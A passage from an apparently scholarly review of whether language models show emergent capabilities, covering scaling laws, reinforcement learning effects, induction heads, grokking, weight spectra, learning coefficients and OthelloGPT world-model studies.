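It is less clear whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models from two families on mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was that after training a model solved a larger share of problems in one attempt but a smaller share at least once in 1,024 attempts.

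Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt but lower it over many attempts, if it makes the model favour some methods over others. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose training raises p from 30% to 80% on one problem, and lowers it from 1% to 0.01% on another that needs a rarer method. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 15.5% to 40%. Given 1,024 attempts, the model solved both problems almost every time before this training, but afterwards it solves the second only about 10% of the time.

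Cheng and colleagues found direct signs of such a shift. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from a model before and after training, and grouped the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a method missing from the 16 earlier answers to the same question. These methods may not have been new to the model, because a method it used 5% of the time before training would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Training doesn't always have a narrowing effect, however. On one planning task that the original model rarely solved, the success rate rose both when the model had one attempt and when it had 1,024.

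They also tested two formulas for how scores rise with reinforcement-learning compute: an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. How well each predicted scores later in training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test, so these laws are less settled than those for pretraining loss.

### Four combinations of loss and capability

Suppose a researcher trains a family of models and plots pretraining loss and test scores against compute. The loss may follow its power law or break from it, and the scores may rise smoothly or jump.

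If both curves are smooth, the larger models may just be doing more of what the smaller ones do. Alternatively, many parts of the network may have reorganised at different sizes, in steps that don't show in the averages. An investigator can tell these apart by checking individual tokens and questions across several seeds. Gradual improvement on nearly all of them would favour the first explanation, and sharp steps at different sizes would favour the second.

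If scores jump while the loss falls smoothly, the cause could be the scoring rule, random variation between training runs, or a real ability that is too rare in the text to affect the average loss. Measuring the loss on the test answers, with several seeds at each model size, controls for the first two. If the jump is real, the investigator can train small models for longer, until they reach the same loss as larger ones. Du and colleagues' results suggest that the ability will then appear at the same loss in models of every size. If it appears only above a certain size, regardless of loss, it probably depends on the network's capacity.

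A broken loss law with smooth test scores is odd, because a change in the exponent for loss should also change the exponents for the tests. The break might be an error in the fit or in the parameter count. It might be real but too small to affect the scores, since doubling the exponent changed the total loss by only 1% after a tenfold increase in compute. Or the improvement might be confined to a kind of text that the tests don't cover, such as computer code. To find out, the investigator should refit the law and then calculate the loss for each kind of text. An error in the parameter count would bend all the curves at the same place, while an improvement in code would bend only the curve for code.

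When the loss curve breaks and scores jump at the same scale, reorganisation is a serious possibility, but a change in training could also cause both, such as better data at that size or more careful tuning of the larger models. The investigator must repeat the runs with the same data and equally good tuning on both sides of the break. If the break and the jump both remain, the investigator should then compare a model from just above the break with a smaller one trained long enough to reach the same loss. If the two have the same abilities, the break may only mean that larger models learn the same things more efficiently. If their abilities differ, size has changed something that the loss doesn't measure.

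### Equal loss and equal data

Two models with the same loss and training data but different abilities would be the clearest exception to the correspondence between loss and capability. The scaling law assigns both the same loss, and the data can't explain why their abilities differ.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a case. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The researchers trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active at a time, all on the same 125 billion tokens.

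Adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss and improved performance on trivia and common-sense questions. Performance on mathematics word problems improved only up to a point and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling. Among models with equal loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed the gap.

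This conflicts with Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that architecture hardly matters, but the architectures they compared didn't include mixtures of experts. Nakamura and colleagues also found that learning rate and initial parameter values could produce similar gaps, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier result. The correspondence between loss and capabilities is probably a good approximation for conventional models with ordinary settings, and less reliable for others.

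Even so, a difference in capability at equal loss does not necessarily mean that one model has reorganised. If one model predicts mathematics better and both have the same average loss, the other must predict something else better. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest such a trade-off, in which extra experts help a model memorise facts more than they help it reason.

How often text requires the ability also matters. A rarely needed ability barely affects the average loss, so one of two models with nearly equal loss could have it without being worse at anything else. If many tokens required the ability, the model without it would need a lower loss on other text to match the average, and calculating the loss separately for each kind of text should show where.

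Runs that differ only in seed are the best place to look for such pairs, because they share the same data and architecture. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million could do so by the end of training, but some runs of smaller models never learned to. Each test used only a single prompt, however, and such a narrow ability could easily differ between models with almost the same loss.

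The grammar models that Zhao and colleagues trained are a cleaner example. Some learned the right rule and others the wrong one, but both rules fitted every training question. The models with the wrong rule therefore didn't need to be better at anything else to reach the same loss on those questions.

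## Changes found inside networks when loss or ability jumps

Test answers showed which rule each of Zhao and colleagues' grammar models had learned, but not how the model applied it. To learn how, researchers have to look inside networks and compare them before and after a jump. Most such studies follow one network through training, so the jumps they describe may not appear on a graph that compares finished models of different sizes.

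### Induction heads

Transformers move information between tokens with *attention heads*. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then takes in information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights, which add up to 1, are the head's attention pattern.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a repeated phrase. Suppose "Dr Okafor" appears early in a text and "Dr" appears again much later. A head in one layer has already marked each token with the identity of the token before it, so "Okafor" is marked as following "Dr". An *induction head* in a later layer attends to tokens with that mark and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. This works even for a name that never appeared in the training text.

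Models with two or more layers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, formed induction heads in a short window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The loss curve has a visible bump there, presumably because ordinary text repeats itself often enough to affect the average loss. Models also came to gain more from earlier context during the window. The gap between their loss on the 50th token of a text and their loss on the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and then hardly changed.

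In small models, removing the induction heads took away most of this gain. One-layer models showed the same sudden improvement when a change to the architecture let a single layer form induction heads. For the largest models, the only evidence is that the heads, the bump and the gain appear together.

### Gradual change before a jump

Some networks memorise their training examples but do badly on all others for a long time, then quite suddenly start to get those right too. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added two numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

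The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. Its score for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b is roughly a total of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different whole numbers k. Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer, some terms are smaller or negative, so the total is lower.

Once they knew this procedure, the researchers could measure how much of it was present in copies of the network saved earlier in training. For one measure, they kept only the five frequencies in the output. For the other, they removed only those five and checked how well the network still did on its training examples. Both measures changed steadily over thousands of steps while test accuracy stayed low. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

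The sudden drop in test loss therefore came near the end of a gradual reorganisation. Training loss didn't track this reorganisation, because the network had memorised its examples before most of it happened. Removing the five frequencies showed that the network relied on them, but it didn't explain the timing of the jump. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that the overall size of the parameters causally affects the length of the delay before test loss drops.

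### Syntactic attention

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. These heads formed during a short window of training in which the loss dropped steeply. Scores on grammar tests rose soon afterwards.

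The researchers then added a term to the training objective that discouraged this kind of attention. Models trained this way did not develop the usual grammatical abilities, which is good evidence that the heads were needed. When the researchers discouraged the attention only briefly, the final model was better, apparently because this kind of attention competes with other useful strategies.

Krakauer and colleagues call this a candidate for emergence "through scaling", because the loss fell as a new structure formed, and that structure also seems to allow a simpler description. They compare it to flocking. But the steep drop came during a training run, so it isn't evidence about model size.

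### Copying attention patterns into an earlier network

Baherwani and colleagues ran a more direct test on ten versions of each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each training run lasted 143,000 steps, and EleutherAI saved a copy of the model every 1,000 steps for most of the run. For a given prompt, the researchers found the first copy in which the right token was the most probable continuation and compared it with the copy saved just before.

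In one prompt, the model had to continue a string of numbers that had started to repeat. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. Over the same interval, some attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on particular tokens. One head attended to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy, much like the pair Olsson and colleagues had described.

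To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers recorded every head's attention pattern in the later copy. They ran the same prompt through the earlier copy and forced one head at a time to use its pattern from the later copy. They picked the 16 heads whose imposed patterns raised the right token's probability the most, and imposed all 16 patterns at once. This recovered most of the gain, even though every parameter still came from the earlier copy. Imposing fewer patterns recovered less, so the ability depended on several heads together.

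The same method worked on other tasks, including indirect object identification, in which a model has to continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom handed the menu to" with the right name.

The result also shows that the change was local. The largest of these models has 384 heads, and the parts that use the heads' output evidently worked already. Choosing the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt probably makes the recovery look a little better than it would on a new prompt. "Abrupt" is also relative, since a Pythia model trains on about 2 billion tokens in 1,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues describe the overall training of these language models as smooth.

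In their small network that computes 16 output bits, individual skills do show up in the loss, so the researchers could compare each drop in loss with the attention patterns. At one drop, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to focusing on the three input bits that determine one output bit. Spreading attention evenly over three bits instead of 16 lowers its entropy from 2.8 nats to 1.1. When the researchers biased every head towards the right bits from the start, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

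This last result weakens the link between abruptness and reorganisation. With or without the bias, the network ends up attending to the right bits, but it learns suddenly only when it has to find them itself. How hard they are to find also depends on the task. Networks could always learn patterns involving very few or nearly all of the input bits. Patterns in between became harder as the number of inputs grew, and at 32 inputs the networks failed to learn them. On a second artificial task, longer inputs turned a smooth loss curve into an abrupt one.

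### From training steps to model size

These studies are good evidence that parts of a network reorganise during training, but weaker evidence about whether larger networks are organised differently. All the models with two or more layers formed induction heads, and their gain from earlier context ended near 0.4 nats regardless of size. A scaling graph of those finished models would have no bend, because they had all already gone through the change.

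Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, reports a similar pattern in networks of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters. As training began, each network went through a large internal change in which its activity collapsed into a small number of dimensions. That number depended on the task but not on the size of the network. For modular arithmetic, it was about two across the 210-fold range of sizes.

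Baherwani and colleagues' results suggest how a change during training could look like a change with size. Larger Pythia models acquired the abilities earlier on average. Suppose an ability is equally likely to appear at any step, and takes on average twice the length of a training run to appear in a small model but a quarter of that length in a large one. By the end of training, the small model has a 39% chance of having the ability and the large one has a 98% chance. Training the small model eight times as long would raise its chance to 98% too. On a graph of finished models, the ability would seem to come with size, although both models could end up with the same attention patterns. Extra training can't make up for size, however, if a model is below the minimum capacity a task needs.

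In some theoretical models, a network's organisation changes at a particular scale, measured by the amount of data. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) uses an order parameter that measures how strongly a network's output matches the one function it has to learn. In both the theory and trained networks, it stays at zero up to a critical number of examples and then rises abruptly. According to the theory, one direction in the weights begins to stand out from the rest at that point. Past the same point, the trained networks' error on new examples falls rapidly, faster than the theory predicts. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also derives a threshold, in examples per input dimension, above which the curvature of the loss has a distinct direction that training can use to find the feature.

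This is the kind of break Krakauer and colleagues have in mind, with error and internal structure changing together at a definite scale. But each of these networks has essentially one thing to learn, whereas a language model has many. If the thresholds for learning them are spread out, the average loss can stay smooth, as in the quantization model.

### Guth and Ménard's claim about double descent

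Krakauer and colleagues reject double descent as evidence of emergence. By their account, though, Guth and Ménard found that the covariance spectrum of a network's weights changes from exponential to scale-free at the double descent peak in the loss. Krakauer and colleagues take this change to mean that the network has acquired new bases for its task, and they do call the result an emergent capability.

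A covariance spectrum describes how incoming weights vary across the neurons in a layer. Each neuron has a list of these weights, and the lists vary more in some directions than in others. The spectrum ranks the directions by variance. If the spectrum is exponential, the variance along the jth direction is proportional to e^(−j/j₀), where j₀ is a fixed scale, like a half-life. If it is scale-free, the variance is proportional to j^(−s).

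With j₀ = 30, the variance falls by 28% between the 10th direction and the 20th, and by 96% between the 100th and the 200th. With a scale-free spectrum and s = 1, it halves over each of these ranges.

*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and two co-authors, 2023) gives evidence for the exponential half of the claim. It reports that trained image classifiers have an exponential spectrum, followed by a tail that looks like random noise. In a layer 128 neurons wide, only about 30 dimensions carried information. As the network was widened, the decay scale of the exponential grew at first and then settled at a finite value.

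The change to a scale-free spectrum is the one result about weights that Krakauer and colleagues accept as emergence, but outsiders can't evaluate it yet. When Krakauer and colleagues wrote about it in September 2025, they cited the work as in preparation. No preprint or article appears to have come out by October 2026, and nobody seems to have checked the result independently. Their summary mentions no intervention. It also doesn't say whether the networks passed the peak by growing or by training for longer, and double descent can happen either way.

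*Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives several scaling regimes for simple networks, with different exponents, and connects each regime to the spectrum of the trained weights. This comes close to proving that a change of exponent can accompany a change inside those networks. But the regimes depend on the amount of data and on weight decay, which the developer chooses.

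*On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) followed image classifiers through training. Their tendency to rely on shape or texture changed direction at almost the same times as the test error. However, the same changes appeared without mislabelled training images, which researchers usually think double descent requires, so they can occur without a peak in the error.

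Other work suggests what a check would have to rule out:

- *Gradual change.* *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes weight spectra that move smoothly towards a power law. The heaviness of the tail varied with batch size, even though all the networks had training losses below 0.01.
- *Noise.* Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, separate learned structure from noise with a cutoff. In a layer with as many inputs as outputs, they discard any direction whose variance is less than four times its starting value. The faint end of a spectrum is exactly where an exponential and a power law differ most.
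- *The choice of range.* *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) measured slopes between the 11th and 200th directions of a related spectrum, and warns that a different range would give different slopes.

A new exponent inside a network can also result from ordinary training. In *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) solved the training of a wide two-layer linear network exactly. The spectrum of its internal activity starts with the same exponent as the input, α. If the strength of what the network must learn falls off with exponent β, part of the spectrum steepens to an exponent of 3α + β and then relaxes to α + β or α + β/2. When α and β are both 1, that exponent goes from 1 to 4 and then to 2 or 1.5.

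Nakamuta and Teramae found similar changes in nonlinear networks. In their exact solution, the directions learn at different speeds, so the changing exponent reflects a gradual process, not a sudden switch from one organisation to another.

An exponential spectrum is already compact, since with j₀ = 30 about 90 directions hold 95% of the variance however wide the layer is. For a scale-free spectrum with s = 1, the same share takes nearly 100 directions in a layer of width 128 and about 6,100 in a layer of width 10,000. Turning scale-free could therefore make the network harder to summarise, whereas reorganisation is supposed to make it easier. However, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) observes that larger models past the peak can be more compressible overall, so the spectrum alone may not show whether a network has become easier to summarise.

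### Detecting reorganisation without choosing a task

The studies of attention heads all started from a task the researchers had in mind, so they would miss any reorganisation that nobody thought to test for. Two other methods are meant to avoid this.

One is the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which measures how freely a network's parameters can move without making its loss much worse. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the local minimum. For small ε, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

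V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Near an ordinary minimum with d parameters, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the minimum. The acceptable settings then fill a region whose width is proportional to √ε and whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. In effect, λ is half the number of parameters that affect the loss, so if half of the d parameters had no effect, λ would be d/4.

λ is also related to description length. Specifying parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum takes about −log₂ V(ε) bits, so each halving of ε adds λ bits. If a network reorganises into a simpler form, λ should fall.

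Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, tracked λ in two small transformers, one of them a two-layer language model. They divided training into stages where the curve of λ levelled off. In the language model, these stages matched the periods when it learned word pairs, then learned longer phrases, then formed induction heads. Some of the stage boundaries are barely visible in the loss curve. The axis was again training steps, and the evidence is a match in timing, with no intervention to show that one change caused the other.

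λ is a single number for a whole network, so it can miss changes inside the network. A change in 16 attention heads out of hundreds might hardly affect it, and a network could replace one procedure with another that is equally simple, leaving λ the same. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* also disputes the theory behind λ, arguing that the theory applies only when the amount of data is roughly exponential in the size of the model. If that is right, λ might still show that something had changed, but researchers would need another explanation of what it measures.

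The other method uses only the model's output. Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, vary some quantity, such as the training step, and compare the text a model produces on either side of each value. A large difference marks a possible transition. The comparison is like asking someone to read a single output and guess which side it came from. They will be right half the time if nothing has changed, and can always be right if the two sides have no outputs in common.

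This method can't detect a change of mechanism that doesn't change the output. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks learn different procedures for modular addition, depending on small changes in their settings or starting values. Two networks using different procedures would look nearly identical from their outputs if both got every sum right.

It can also find transitions where nothing inside the network has changed. Arnold and colleagues detected some when they varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens but doesn't alter its parameters.

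Hong and Hong (2025) used word statistics instead in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked the length, variety and correctness of its words. They compared the word counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently. Several of these measures changed together early in training, when the model began producing real words rather than fragments, but the usual loss curves did not show this transition.

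Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous, so the change can't be a scoring artefact of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues described. This argument is not entirely convincing, because counting correct words is a small-scale form of exact-match scoring. If accuracy per letter rises from 70% to 90%, the share of correct five-letter words rises from about 17% to 59%. Their measures also describe the text the model writes, so they can't establish a reorganisation inside the model by Krakauer and colleagues' standard.

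### A board model or a bag of heuristics

Krakauer and colleagues require both a change inside a network and a shorter description that predicts what the network will do. The best-known attempt to find such a description concerns OthelloGPT.

In Othello, players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from random legal games. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly without being given the board or the rules. The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The best probes got more than 98% of the squares right.

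Describing the board can take far fewer bits than listing the moves. Each square is black, white or empty, so a position takes about 100 bits, while the order of up to 60 moves can take about 270. The network itself keeps hundreds of numbers for every move.

In a 2024 forum post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, J. Y. Lin and three co-authors challenged the idea that the network has a tidy model of the board. They argued that it works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares. A typical rule might be that if someone has just played on a particular square and two of its neighbours are occupied, a certain disc has changed colour. Krakauer and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that the model is as compressed as the original work implied. They also say there is only weak evidence that the board representation causes the network's predictions.

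The second complaint seems too harsh, because Li and colleagues did intervene. They altered the network's internal activity so that the probes read a different board, and the network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on that board.

Whether the first complaint matters depends on what the description is for. If the board is enough to predict the network's next move, it doesn't matter how untidily the network computes the board. Fluid dynamics similarly works because engineers can ignore the messy collisions between molecules. A bag of heuristics becomes a problem when its rules give a wrong result, because an investigator then needs the individual rules to predict the mistake.

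If the network uses a board, it should make the same predictions after any pair of move sequences that lead to the same position. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well, but a similar one trained on championship games treated most such pairs as different. Both had done well on earlier tests.

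Even if the rules of Othello predict the network's output well, the network may not contain anything compact, because the rules predict the legal moves of any perfect player, including one that looks up every position in a giant table. The intervention on the board is therefore essential to the case. With it, the network trained on random games comes fairly close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. But the experiment involved no jump in loss or ability, and it didn't compare networks of different sizes.

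Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network is probably the best match for emergence. The network has more than 200,000 parameters, but a formula with five frequencies predicts its answers to sums it never saw in training. Removing the parts of the output that the formula leaves out did not make the answers worse. The formula is thus a shorter description of the inside of the network, tested by intervention, and it began to apply during training. However, the network learned only one small task, and its training is also evidence that such a reorganisation can be gradual.

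The evidence from language models is less complete. Baherwani and colleagues can say which heads matter for a prompt, but they still need the rest of the network to produce an answer. A coarse-grained description would have to predict the answer to a new prompt from the attention patterns alone. Chen and colleagues' syntactic heads might support such a description for grammar, though nobody seems to have tried this across models of different sizes.

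Evidence of reorganisation looks harder to find in a large commercial model. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers, who traced how such a model arrives at its responses and found that a faithful account apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". A shorter description may exist, but until someone finds one, a claim that these models have reorganised lacks the evidence that complexity scientists consider essential.
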